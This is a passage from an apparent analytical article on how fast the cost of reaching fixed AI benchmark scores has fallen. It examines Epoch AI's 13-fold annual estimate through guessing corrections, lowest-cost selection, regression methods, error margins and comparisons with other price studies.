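The 81.25% threshold that TechSpot gives for GPQA Diamond and the 75% in Roodman and Bye's example are probably the same level, before and after the correction for guessing that Epoch uses in its capabilities index:

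corrected score = (raw score − score from guessing) ÷ (100% − score from guessing)

A corrected score of 75% is three quarters of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The threshold was probably chosen as a corrected score, since 75% is a more natural choice than the equivalent raw score of 81.25%.

The models in the example support this reading. When OpenAI released o3-mini, it reported a score of 79.7% on GPQA Diamond at high effort. For o3, it reported 83.3%. Both are above a raw 75%, and o3-mini's tokens were much cheaper, so an example about the cheapest way to reach that score should have started with o3-mini. Only o3 scored above 81.25%. This is an inference, because Epoch's own tests may have given slightly different scores and Roodman and Bye don't mention a correction.

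If it's right, GPT-5.6 Luna did better than the summary suggests. A raw score of 81.25% takes 161 correct answers out of 198, compared with 149 for 75%.

The correction matters when researchers want to use the same levels on several benchmarks. It doesn't change the cost of reaching a level, because the same models pass whether Epoch calls that level 75% or 81.25%. The table shows the raw scores a model would need on three benchmarks. Apart from 75% on GPQA Diamond, the levels in the table are only illustrations.

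| Corrected level | GPQA Diamond | Chess Puzzles | FrontierMath |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 43.75% | about 27% | 25% |
| 50% | 62.5% | about 52% | 50% |
| 75% | 81.25% | about 76% | 75% |

A model could score 25% on GPQA Diamond by picking answers at random, so a 25% level on that test would be meaningless without a correction for guessing. The same score on FrontierMath would have been impressive for most of the period. Even after the correction, a given level can be much harder to reach on one test than on another.

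### Picking the cheapest model

For each performance level and date, Epoch finds the lowest cost per question among models that score at or above that level. Models that score well above it count because a buyer who needs a score of 75% would also accept 90% at a lower price.

Suppose one new model comes out each quarter, and none of them changes its price afterwards. The numbers in this table are invented.

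| Quarter | New model's score | New model's cost per question | Lowest cost of 70% | Lowest cost of 75% | Lowest cost of 78% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76% | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 | None |
| 1 | 72% | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.30 | None |
| 2 | 80% | $0.12 | $0.05 | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| 3 | 77% | $0.20 | $0.05 | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| 4 | 75% | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.12 |

At the 75% level, the lowest price starts at $0.30 with the first model. The model from quarter 1 is much cheaper but scores only 72%, so the lowest price doesn't change. In quarter 2, a model passes at $0.12 and becomes the cheapest. The next model also passes, but it costs $0.20, so the lowest price stays at $0.12. The last model just reaches 75% and costs $0.02. Over the year, the lowest price falls 15-fold, or by 49% a quarter.

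The same five models give different results at other levels. The cost of reaching 70% also falls 15-fold, but most of that fall comes in quarter 1. Only one model reaches 78%, so the price at that level never changes. Raising the level from 75% to 78% therefore changes the result from a 15-fold fall to no fall, which is a good reason to use many levels and several benchmarks.

The lowest cost can go up only if a seller raises its price or withdraws a model. If the seller withdrew the $0.12 model at the start of quarter 3, someone who needed a score of 75% would have to pay $0.20. Roodman and Bye don't say whether Epoch removes withdrawn models. Keeping them would make some prices too low, although sellers usually withdraw a model after a newer one has undercut it.

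Taking the minimum has a basis in economics. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) builds on the economist Farrell's theory of productive efficiency, which compares producers with the best performance anyone has achieved. It defines "cost-of-pass" as the expected cost of one correct solution, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. The frontier is the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models and human experts. Including experts caps the frontier at the cost of hiring one, because a sensible buyer would do that if every model cost more per correct answer.

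This method has no minimum score, so it includes models that fall just short of 75%. In the invented data, the 72% model costs 5 cents per attempt, or 6.9 cents per correct answer, compared with 39 cents per correct answer for the first model. The price would therefore drop almost sixfold in quarter 1, when Epoch's method shows no change at 75%.

The calculation assumes that the buyer can recognise a wrong answer and try again, and that each attempt has an independent chance of success. The second assumption can fail, because a model that lacks the relevant physics knowledge may get the same question wrong every time. Epoch's approach suits a buyer who needs a certain level of reliability from a single attempt.

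### From o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna

In Roodman and Bye's example, the cost per question falls from $0.30 to $0.0004. Dividing the first price by the second gives 750, slightly more than the 725-fold fall they report, because both prices are rounded. A 725-fold fall from exactly $0.30 would end at $0.000414.

The rate depends on when the fall began. The likely performance level and the $0.30 cost both suggest that the starting model was o3, so the fall should be measured from o3's release. The summary uses 31 January, but Epoch AI's table of model capabilities gives o3's release date as 16 April 2025. The table dates GPT-5.6 Luna to 9 July 2026. Five days before the summary came out, Tabarrok also dated o3 to January in his post about the full report, so the mistake was probably already in the report.

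Luna was released 5.74 quarters after the January date, so a 725-fold fall in cost works out to 1 − (1/725)^(1/5.74), or 68% per quarter. Counting from April gives 4.92 quarters and a rate of 74%. Using the January date therefore makes this fall look slower than it was.

However, correcting o3's date could also change the starting price. The January date makes o3 the first model to reach 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, so its price is the starting price. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 31 March 2025, before o3's actual release, and may have reached that level first and for less money. Google reported a score of 84%, and the model's output tokens cost a quarter as much as o3's. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was first and cheaper, o3 was never the cheapest model at that level, and the fall should start from a price below $0.30.

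If Gemini 2.5 Pro used as many tokens per question as o3, it would have cost about 7.5 cents. The table compares that starting point with the others and includes Luna's probable launch price, which was about five times its September price.

| Start of the fall | Price used for Luna | Total fall | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 in January | $0.0004 | 725-fold | 68% | About 100-fold |
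| o3 in April | $0.0004 | 725-fold | 74% | About 210-fold |
| o3 in April | Probable launch price | 145-fold | 64% | About 57-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, at an assumed 7.5 cents | $0.0004 | About 180-fold | 64% | About 59-fold |

All four rates are well above the 47% average. The first two are also higher than the 66% that Roodman and Bye estimate for a performance level that models have only just reached, even though both cover more than a year and the fall should have slowed in that time. Either prices fell unusually fast in this example, or one of the prices is wrong.

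The date matters less to the headline result, which averages over many levels. But if Epoch's data contain the same mistake, Epoch could have counted o3's price from too early a date at every level where o3 was briefly the cheapest model.

### Lucky passes

The risk that a lucky run sets the price grows quickly with the number of cheap models available. Suppose a cheap model would average 79.25% on GPQA Diamond over many runs, two points too low to pass. If its score typically varies by two points from run to run, it has about a 16% chance of passing on a single try. With ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is 82%.

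The obvious remedy is to repeat the test and average the scores. Averaging 16 runs cuts the typical variation from two points to half a point, and the chance that any one of these models passes falls below one in 10,000. Epoch ran at least one early model 16 times on GPQA Diamond. If it did this for every model, lucky runs are a minor problem on that benchmark. Repeated runs would also be affordable, because the models most likely to cause the problem are the cheap ones.

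When a model passes a level by luck, the size of the error depends on how much cheaper it is than a model that truly reaches the level. On *Razavi-Bench*, raising the score from 88% to 95% makes answers about 2.7 times as expensive, or roughly 15% more for each point. At that rate, accepting a model two points below the level would make the price about a quarter too low. Costs fall by that much in about six weeks at Epoch's headline rate. If the error affected only the last price in a three-year series, it would raise the measured quarterly fall from 46% to 47%.

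The error can be much larger when only a few models are available. In the invented data, if the 72% model had scored at least 75% by luck, the price of a 75% score would have fallen from $0.30 to $0.05.

Some cheap models are better at benchmarks than at other work, a second problem that more runs can't fix. Developers often make small models by distillation, training them on the output of a larger model. Epoch AI has warned that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle overall, so falling costs may partly be an artefact of the tests. Looking for the cheapest model that passes makes this worse, because it favours small models with inflated scores. After allowing for this, Epoch still considered a 5- to 10-fold fall each year very fast.

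### When one model sets the price

Because the method follows only the cheapest model, a single release can account for most of a trend. Without the last model in the invented data, the cost of a 75% score would have ended the year at $0.12 instead of $0.02, and the quarterly fall would have been 20% instead of 49%.

The same model can also be the cheapest at many levels and on several benchmarks. Luna is a likely example, because it scores 156 on Epoch's capabilities index, compared with 147 for o3, and so probably passes most levels that o3 could reach. If Luna was the cheapest model at ten levels, a mistake in its price would affect all ten results, which would seem to confirm one another even though they depended on the same price. Luna may also have contributed to the sudden drop in FrontierMath costs in mid-2026, although OpenAI released two more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6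 Terra, on the same day.

Researchers can test for this by leaving out one model at a time and seeing how much the result changes. They can also track the second-cheapest model that passes. In the invented data, the second-lowest cost of a 75% score is $0.30 in quarter 2, $0.20 in quarter 3 and $0.12 in quarter 4, an average fall of 37% a quarter. That is slower than the fall in the lowest cost, but it doesn't depend on the last model's exact price, and would be the same if that model cost $0.10 instead of $0.02. It does depend on that model being on sale. Without it, the second-lowest cost would have stayed at $0.20 in quarter 4, and the average fall would have been only 18% a quarter.

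Roodman and Bye don't mention either check. Using five benchmarks gives some protection against odd scores, since an odd score on one won't affect the others. It doesn't protect against an error in a model's price, because the same price is used on each benchmark.

### Buyers who don't switch

The lowest cost is what someone would pay if they always used the cheapest model that was good enough. But *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿, points out that users don't look for the cheapest model for every task. A company that wants to switch has to test the new model on its own work and may have to rewrite its prompts. It might reasonably decide the saving isn't worth the trouble, especially if its AI bill is small.

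Buyers who are slow to switch to cheaper models pay more, but their costs don't necessarily fall more slowly. At Epoch's headline rate, a 13-fold fall per year, a buyer who is always three months behind pays about 1.9 times the lowest cost, and one who is always six months behind pays about 3.6 times that cost. Because these delays stay constant, both buyers' costs still fall 13-fold a year.

Zhu calculates that statisticians miss 87% of the quality-adjusted fall in token prices when they follow the same models from month to month. A buyer who never switches models would miss roughly the same share.

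People who do switch often choose a better model over a cheaper one. *Razavi-Bench* compared the cost of fully correct answers from models released before 2026 and models released since July 2026, using questions that both groups could answer. The median cost fell 25%, from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents. Even that fall came from cheaper models becoming able to answer questions that previously required expensive ones. For any given question, the cost of a fully correct answer rose because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. But the cost of reaching a fixed score on the same benchmark fell sharply.

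## Fitting the rate of decline

Epoch AI's lowest-cost series are separate price histories, one for each performance level on each benchmark. Researchers usually estimate a single rate from such data with a regression, which finds the line closest to a set of points. They fit the line to the logarithm of the cost because a price that falls by the same percentage every quarter makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

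Roodman and Bye give the results of this step in their summary, but not the equation, the weights or a margin of error. The simplest equation that would produce a figure like theirs is:

ln(cost of level L in quarter t) = a(L) + b × t + u

The intercept, a(L), is the starting height of the line for level L, so each level can have its own starting price. The slope, b, is the change in the logarithm of the cost each quarter, and all the levels share it. The last term, u, is the gap between the line and the actual price. The usual method, ordinary least squares, finds the intercepts and slope that minimize the sum of the squared gaps. The quarterly decline is 1 − exp(b), so a slope of −0.635 gives a decline of 47%.

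In the invented data from the previous section, the lowest cost of a 75% score was $0.30 for two quarters, then $0.12 for two quarters, then $0.02. Fitting the natural log of cost by ordinary least squares gives a slope of −0.633 per quarter, which is a 47% decline each quarter. The fitted line starts at $0.43 and ends at $0.034, so it's too high at both ends.

### Combining the levels

Separate intercepts matter because models reach hard levels later and at higher prices. Fitting the three invented levels separately gives price declines of 42% a quarter for a 70% score, 47% for 75% and zero for 78%. One regression with a shared slope and separate intercepts gives 41%, while using a single intercept for all three levels gives 36%. The single-intercept estimate is lower because the 78% level enters the data in quarter 2 at 12 cents, when a 70% score costs only 5 cents, and adding this more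 expensive level makes prices appear to fall more slowly.

The shared slope of 41% is well above the 32% that comes from averaging the three rates in log points, because the regression gives little weight to the 78% level, which has only three quarters of data. A series' weight grows roughly with the cube of its length, so a 12-quarter series gets about eight times the weight of a six-quarter one. If Epoch pooled its data this way, levels that models reached in 2023 would have a large influence on the result, and a benchmark with many levels would count for more than one with few. Researchers who want each benchmark to count equally can fit them separately and average the five slopes.

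### What counts as a data point

Even for a single level, the result depends on which points the line has to fit. These are four reasonable ways to measure the fall in the invented cost of a 75% score:

| Points used | Number of points | Fall per quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest cost in every quarter | 5 | 47% |
| Only the quarters with a new lowest cost | 3 | 49% |
| Lowest cost in every month | 13 | 39% |
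| Every model that scored at least 75% | 4 | 42% |

Fitting only the new lows gives the steepest decline here, but it ignores any later period when the price stops falling. If the price stayed at $0.02 for another year, there would be no new low, so the estimated rate would still be 49%. The rate from a line fitted through every quarter would drop to 33%.

Monthly data give a slower fall because the $0.02 price applies to only one of the 13 months. With two more months of data at the same price, the rate rises from 39% to 46%. A study that ends just after a big price cut can therefore produce a different rate from one that ends a little later, even if no price has changed in between.

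Including every model that passes measures something closer to the typical price. The result is lower than 47% because the quarter 3 model scored above 75% but cost more than one already on sale. The regressions in *The Price of Progress* control for quality rather than using a lowest-cost series, so they estimate how cost changes over time among models of equal quality. This uses more of the data, but the estimate partly depends on models that a careful buyer would never choose.

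### Three lines through the same points

Researchers can agree on the data points and still disagree about the rate of decline. The two-month halving time for coding costs, which an earlier section compared with Epoch's 3.3 months, was a middle estimate. That analysis fitted its data in three ways, using WeirdML and a second benchmark, Aider Polyglot, which has 225 programming exercises in six languages.

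| What the method minimises | Aider Polyglot: time to halve | Equivalent annual fall | WeirdML: time to halve | Equivalent annual fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaps in cost (ordinary least squares) | 2.43 months | 31-fold | 2.37 months | 33-fold |
| Gaps in both cost and time | 1.41 months | About 360-fold | 1.99 months | 65-fold |
| Gaps in time | 1.03 months | About 3,200-fold | 1.67 months | About 150-fold |

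On Aider Polyglot, the estimated annual fall in cost differs by a factor of about 100 depending on the method. All three methods would give the same estimate if the points lay exactly on a line, and their estimates diverge as the points scatter. Dividing the shortest halving time by the longest gives the share of the variation in log cost that the line explains. This share is about 42% for Aider Polyglot and 70% for WeirdML. The Aider Polyglot data covered only about a year and lacked many small, cheap models, so its larger scatter isn't surprising.

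Ordinary least squares is the natural choice for Epoch's purpose because researchers know when a model came out, so most of the error is in the scores and costs. It also gives the slowest decline of the three methods. If Epoch used it, its 3.3 months is best compared with the coding result of about 2.4 months rather than two. Coding costs still fell faster on that comparison, but by a smaller margin.

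### The margin of error

Five data points give only a rough estimate of a trend. For the invented 75% series, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the decline of 8% to 69% a quarter. Epoch has many more points, but the number of independent points is much smaller than the total, because a model that sets the price at one level usually sets it at the neighbouring levels too.

Treating data points set by the same models as independent makes a result look much too precise. Suppose a researcher tracks ten levels between 74.1% and 75%, and the same models set the price at all ten. The regression now has 50 points and the interval narrows to 42–52%, although the researcher has learned nothing new. The coding analysis left out error bars for this reason.

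A better method is to resample the models. A computer draws models at random from the original list, allowing repeats, until it has a new list of the same length. It then rebuilds every lowest-cost series from the new list and refits the line. The spread of the results over thousands of repetitions gives the interval. When the original list is long, any particular model is missing from about 37% of the new lists, so the interval reflects how much the trend depends on single releases. In the invented example, removing the $0.02 model reduces the decline from 47% to 24%.

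The differences between benchmarks give a rough idea of the uncertainty in Epoch's own figure. Roodman and Bye report declines of 39% to 43% a quarter for game puzzles and 50% to 52% for mathematics. If the ends of these ranges are the rates for four separate benchmarks, and those benchmarks are a random sample of possible tests, the 95% interval is about 36% to 55% a quarter, or 6-fold to 24-fold a year. The interval is wide because four benchmarks are a small sample.

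Intervals of this kind don't cover errors that affect all the tests at once, such as contamination. When Zhu removed benchmarks with signs of contamination, the quality-adjusted index moved by 0.49 log points a year. A shift of that size in Epoch's result would change the 13-fold annual fall to about 8-fold or 21-fold, depending on its direction.

### Rates by benchmark

Roodman and Bye found that costs fell more slowly on game puzzles and faster on mathematics. The differences look small over a quarter but are large over the whole study, as the last column shows for three years at each rate.

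| Benchmarks | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | Fall over three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold | About 380- to 850-fold |
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold | About 2,000-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold | About 4,100- to 6,700-fold |

Their summary has no separate rate for GPQA Diamond, but it can be estimated from the other figures. If the ranges are again the rates for four benchmarks and the overall figure is a simple average of all five in log points, the rate for GPQA Diamond is about 50% a quarter. Because the published figures are rounded, it could be anywhere from about 45% to 54%. Giving GPQA Diamond half the total weight would lower the central estimate only to 48%.

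A single rate describes some of these histories poorly. TechSpot reports that costs fell steadily on some tests, while on others they stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, as on FrontierMath in mid-2026. A cost that stays flat for four quarters has to fall 32-fold in the fifth to average a 50% decline per quarter.

A straight line spreads a drop like that over quarters in which the price didn't change. Suppose the price of reaching a score is $1 for six quarters and then falls to 2 cents. A line fitted just before the drop shows no decline. With the first quarter at the new price included, it shows a fall of 34% a quarter. After another quarter at 2 cents, it shows 43%, though the price hasn't moved again.

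A buyer who expected mathematics costs to halve every quarter would have budgeted a sixteenth of the current price for the following year. During FrontierMath's flat period, that buyer would have needed nearly the full price.

Zhu used a more flexible method, which estimates a separate change for each month within a moving window instead of one slope for the whole period. This makes a year with no change visible in the results. But each monthly estimate uses less data and is less certain, so researchers who want one number for a long period still have to average the estimates.

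### Why the fall slows down

The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the performance level. Roodman and Bye report that prices fall 66% a quarter for new levels and 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to 75-fold and 4.7-fold declines a year. They describe the later rate as half as fast, which is true of the percentages. In log points, the rate drops from 1.08 to 0.39 a quarter, so the later fall is only about 36% as fast. The price halves in just under two months at the initial rate and in 5.4 months at the later one.

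A regression can allow for this by adding a term for the square of a level's age:

ln(cost of level L) = a(L) + b × age + c × age² + u

The slope is now b + 2c × age, which changes by the same amount every quarter. With age in quarters, b has to be about −1.08 and c about 0.043 to match the two published rates. The cost would then fall about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second, or roughly 350-fold in total.

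This equation can't be extended much further, because its slope reaches zero after a little over three years and the predicted price then rises. Letting the rate of decline shrink by a constant percentage each quarter also matches the two published rates, but it gives a 220-fold fall over the first two years and at most a further 20-fold fall after that. Roodman and Bye's two rates aren't enough to determine which curve is closer to the truth.

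They suggest the decline slows because early prices include a premium that competition and better technology remove. *Observations about LLM inference pricing* explains that when many firms compete and the price is well above the cost of supplying one more unit, a new firm can make money by undercutting the others. A company with the only model at a given level of performance doesn't face that threat yet.

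Open-weight models offer a partial test, because several companies can sell the same model soon after its release and none can charge much of a premium. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* looked at prices by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The prices of open models fell much less than those of all models together, and at more similar rates across high and low scores, as one would expect if lost premiums caused many of the steepest falls. The trend for all models also changed slope around May 2024, possibly because cheap open models had forced companies to charge less for their next proprietary ones.

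But the premium can't easily explain all of the slowing. If costs had fallen at the later rate of 32% a quarter from the start, they would have dropped 22-fold in two years instead of 220-fold to 350-fold. For profit alone to explain the difference, the first seller would have to charge 10 to 16 times the competitive price, a profit margin of 90% or more. Better technology probably accounts for much of the early fall, a possibility Roodman and Bye leave open.

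The order in which companies release their models may also help explain why costs fall steeply at first. OpenAI released o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini on the same day. If o1-preview had come out one day earlier, the cost of a 35% score on WeirdML would have shown a huge drop at the start. Developers often follow a large model with a small one that performs almost as well. Each time they do, the cost of reaching a new performance level falls steeply at first, even if the large model's price included no premium.

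### New levels and old ones

The table shows how much the average depends on a study's mix of performance levels. The average combines levels that models have just reached, where costs fall 66% a quarter, with levels they reached two years ago, where costs fall 32% a quarter.

| Share of data from new levels | Average fall per quarter | Average fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32% | 4.7-fold |
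| 25% | 43% | 9-fold |
| 36% | 47% | 13-fold |
| 50% | 52% | 19-fold |
| 75% | 60% | 37-fold |
| All | 66% | 75-fold |

Epoch's data cover every age in between, so the 36% isn't an estimate for its actual mix of ages. But two studies could use the same prices and find 9-fold and 37-fold declines by choosing different performance levels. If the rate slows evenly with age, 47% a quarter is the rate for a level that models first reached about 15 months ago. The cost should fall faster for a capability that first became possible last month and more slowly for one that is three years old.

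The mix of older and newer performance levels can also change while the industry stays the same. GPQA Diamond has almost no room for new levels, so its existing levels will get older each year and its average rate of decline should gradually fall. The rate on a new and difficult benchmark should start high because its levels will be new.

That makes the slow fall on game puzzles harder to explain. No frontier model had reached 40% on Chess Puzzles when Epoch published the test in December 2025, so models had first reached any chess level above 40% less than a year before the study. Costs at those levels should have been falling quickly. Either most of the chess data came from lower scores, or costs on these puzzles fall unusually slowly for levels reached so recently.

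The effect of a level's age is also hard to separate from the effect of the calendar date. A level that was two years old in 2026 dates from 2024, when a different set of companies was competing. If prices across the market began to fall faster in 2025, the faster decline would affect the entire history of young levels but only the later quarters of old ones. Comparing all the young levels with all the old ones could therefore make a change in the market look like an effect of age. The best check is to follow individual levels as they get older.

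Some evidence suggests that prices have begun to fall faster. In its March 2025 analysis, Epoch AI fitted a separate line for each performance level and found that the fastest drops had all come in the most recent year, so it was unsure whether they would last. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post from CatalystNeuro, which makes software for neuroscience data, used cost per task as measured by Artificial Analysis. It found in August 2026 that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 30-fold in a year, equivalent to 57% a quarter, and that the decline was accelerating.

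This is consistent with the slowing that Roodman and Bye describe. The cost of each level can fall more slowly as the level ages, while the costs of newer levels fall faster than those of earlier levels did at the same age. A straight line fitted to the whole period doesn't show either change. The average rate of decline therefore depends on models continuing to reach new levels. If they stopped, the existing levels would all age, and the average would probably drop towards 32% a quarter or below.

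### Before 2023

The AI line on the chart in Stewart's newsletter starts in 2021, two years before the benchmark measurements begin. Roodman and Bye rely on their coarser evidence for the period back to GPT-3's full release in November 2021. TechSpot describes the earlier figures as estimates from research and extrapolated trends.

The three-year measurement can't start earlier with the same tests. GPT-3 would have had little chance of scoring well on FrontierMath or GPQA Diamond, so those tests have no useful price for 2021. A researcher has to measure how fast the cost of matching GPT-3's score fell on an easier test, then join that rate to the later one. Statistical agencies do something similar when they replace an old product in a price index. The joined series shows how prices changed in each period, but it doesn't track the price of a single score throughout.

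Epoch AI had already done part of this work in its March 2025 analysis, which used GPT-3's MMLU score of 43.9% as one of its performance levels. It measured price per token, which is less of a problem for this period because models didn't yet write long reasoning before answering. Neither Roodman and Bye nor TechSpot says whether the extension uses this level.

Token prices from the investment firm Work-Bench allow a rough check. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. Developers could run Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, for $1 by late 2023, and its successor Llama 3.1 8B for about $0.10 by mid-2024. If both models were at least as good as GPT-3, the price of GPT-3-level performance fell at least 60-fold by late 2023, or nearly 8-fold a year, and at least 600-fold by mid-2024, or about 11-fold a year. Both rates are a little below Epoch's 13-fold, but even cheaper models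 may have matched GPT-3 by those dates.

The extension greatly increases the total fall but changes the average rate only slightly. Adding the 22 months from November 2021 to September 2023 at 13-fold a year multiplies the three-year fall by about 100. If prices fell only 8-fold a year in those 22 months, the factor would be about 45, but the average for the whole period would still be between 10- and 11-fold a year.

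## Checking the rate against other measurements

Other researchers have measured annual falls in AI prices ranging from less than twofold to 900-fold. Much of the spread comes from differences in what they priced. Studies that hold a benchmark score fixed, as Epoch did, mostly find falls of 5- to 50-fold a year. Zhu's index of the whole market shows a fall of less than twofold a year.

### Prices at a fixed score

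Epoch AI's March 2025 analysis is the closest in design to the 2026 report. It covers models from GPT-3 (November 2021) to Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) on six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, two sets of competition mathematics problems, the coding test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's choices between two models' answers. For each of 21 performance levels, Epoch fitted a line to the lowest price per million tokens.

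The fitted prices in the published data fell by a median of about 47-fold a year across the 21 levels. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU was among the slowest to fall, at about 9-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond fell fastest, at about 900-fold a year.

That 900-fold figure comes from four models released over seven months. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 62-fold, and would have fallen 900-fold in a year if it had kept falling as quickly for another five months. Most of the drop came from the last of the four, Microsoft's Phi 4. Without it, the same calculation gives about 31-fold a year.

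In the longest series, the price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU fell about 12-fold a year between November 2021 and October 2024. This is a price per token, but it supports Epoch's later claim that the 13-fold rate goes back to 2021.

Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT measured something closer to Epoch's cost per question. In *The Price of Progress*, they multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token prices, from April 2024 to November 2025. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

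log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of the score + β₂ × time + error

The log-odds of a score is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The slope β₂ measures how fast cost changes when the score stays the same. The main results leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer would have no reason to choose it.

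| Benchmark | Annual fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Annual fall, all models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4- to 11.5-fold | 3.8-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3- to 25.9-fold | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7- to 32-fold | 1.6-fold |

The coding result, from SWE-bench Verified, has only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that costs did not fall. The GPQA Diamond figure also averages very different rates. When the researchers grouped models by score, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

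They give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch's in 2025: they counted the extra tokens that newer models use, studied a later period, and included many more models. The first reason probably matters least. None of the models that set a price in Epoch's 2025 data was a reasoning model, so long hidden reasoning can't have distorted those series much. The short series behind Epoch's fastest rates are a more likely cause.

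The 2026 rates are closer. Roodman and Bye's rate of 16- to 19-fold for mathematics is within the MIT interval for OTIS Mock AIME. The rate of about 16-fold inferred earlier for GPQA Diamond is above the MIT interval, but the MIT data stop in November 2025 and don't include models such as GPT-5.6 Luna.

Other measurements of how fast the cost of a fixed score falls vary by benchmark. *Cost-of-Pass* found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024, although both test competition mathematics. CatalystNeuro reported a 30-fold fall for the year to August 2026, which is about the same as the rate for short coding tasks.

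### How much comes from better algorithms

*The Price of Progress* also estimates how much of the fall in cost comes from better algorithms, which here means anything that lets a model do the same work with less computing, including better training data and distillation. Nobody can observe this share directly, so the researchers removed the effects of the other causes and examined what was left.

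They began with open-weight models because competition between sellers should keep their prices near the cost of computing. Among the best-value open models, costs fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold a year on OTIS Mock AIME.

The next step was to allow for cheaper hardware. Using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing performance falls 30% a year, they divided each rate by 1/0.7, or 1.43. That leaves 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year for algorithms. The difference between the rates for open models and for all models gives a rough figure for competition. In log points, these parts add up to the total:

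| Source of the fall, in log points a year | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better algorithms | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Cheaper hardware | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Competition | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Total | 1.67 | 2.46 |

Algorithms account for 70% of the fall on one benchmark and 48% on the other. But the threefold estimate depends heavily on leaving out poor-value models. Including every open model lowers the figure for algorithms to 1.9-fold on OTIS Mock AIME and to 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, so costs on GPQA Diamond rose slightly after allowing for hardware. The main estimate therefore describes progress among the best open models, and a typical new release may not be any cheaper than earlier models with the same score.

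At these rates, algorithms and hardware would together cut costs about 4.6-fold a year. Epoch's figure is a 13-fold annual fall, so a further factor of 2.8 a year remains to be explained. It is hard to believe that shrinking profit margins explain all of it, because sellers' prices would have had to fall 21-fold relative to their costs over three years. Technology probably improved faster than the MIT estimate among the cheapest models, or in the months that the MIT data don't cover.

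### A price index for the whole market

Zhu wanted to build an index that a statistical agency could use, which has to cover all the models on sale. Agencies usually follow the same products over time, but this works badly when improvements arrive in new products. In an invented market with six models, for example, no prices change after launch, and the first three models stay on sale.

| Invented model | On sale from | Capability | Price per million tokens |
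| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U | Year 1 | 0 | $1 |
| V | Year 1 | 1 | $2 |
| W | Year 1 | 2 | $4 |
| X | Year 2 | 1 | $1 |
| Y | Year 2 | 2 | $2 |
| Z | Year 2 | 3 | $4 |

An agency that follows U, V and W sees no change in price. But a buyer who needs a capability of 2 can switch from W to Y and pay half as much. Zhu's main method gives a result between the two. It fits this equation to all the models on sale:

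log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect + error

The month effects show how prices change at constant capability. In the invented market, β is 0.55 and average capability rises from 1 to 1.5, while the average price stays the same. The index therefore falls by 0.55 × 0.5, or 0.28 log points, a drop of 24%. It falls by less than the cheapest price does because the old models stay on sale at their old prices and each counts as much as a new one.

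For the real calculation, Zhu estimated each model's capability from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using a statistical model from educational testing that also estimates how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. About 500 models had both a capability estimate and a price. The regression covers 13 months at a time because the premium for capability kept changing. In the first version of the index, the same step up in capability raised the price by 120% in the earliest window and by 57% in the latest.

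Zhu revised the index in November 2026, and the new results replace several figures quoted in earlier sections. Between January 2025 and July 2026, prices fell by 0.07 log points a year for the same models and by 0.51 after adjusting for quality, compared with 0.10 and 0.73 in the first version. The revised quality-adjusted fall is 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.1- to 2.4-fold. Tracking only the same models still misses about 86% of that fall.

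The rate changed mainly because Zhu dropped August 2026. Prices for most months came from archived web pages, but August's came from live pages, which listed models under different labels. Only 9 of July's 295 listings had a match in August. Among 203 models that could be matched in other ways, the median price change was zero. Yet the index would have to fall about 32% in that month alone to account for the difference between the new rate and the old one. Zhu dropped the month after seeing this, although a rule set beforehand would have kept it. The decision looks right, since the drop coincided with a change of source and most of the matched models kept their prices.

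Zhu also withdrew the finding that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. The evidence for it had been weak from the start. In the first version, estimates of the change in that price ranged from a 36% annual fall to a fourfold rise, and a longer regression window reversed the comparison with token prices. Zhu had only one measurement of token use for each model, so the index couldn't show whether a model used fewer tokens after its release.

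The 0.51 also depends on other choices. Zhu's main method draws 20 possible capability values for each model to reflect uncertainty in the estimates. Treating the best estimate as exact gives 0.89, probably because random errors in the capability estimates weaken the measured link between capability and price, so each improvement in quality counts for less. Starting one month later gives 0.43, and 25-month windows, which cover only the first seven months of 2026, show no clear fall.

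### The contamination audit

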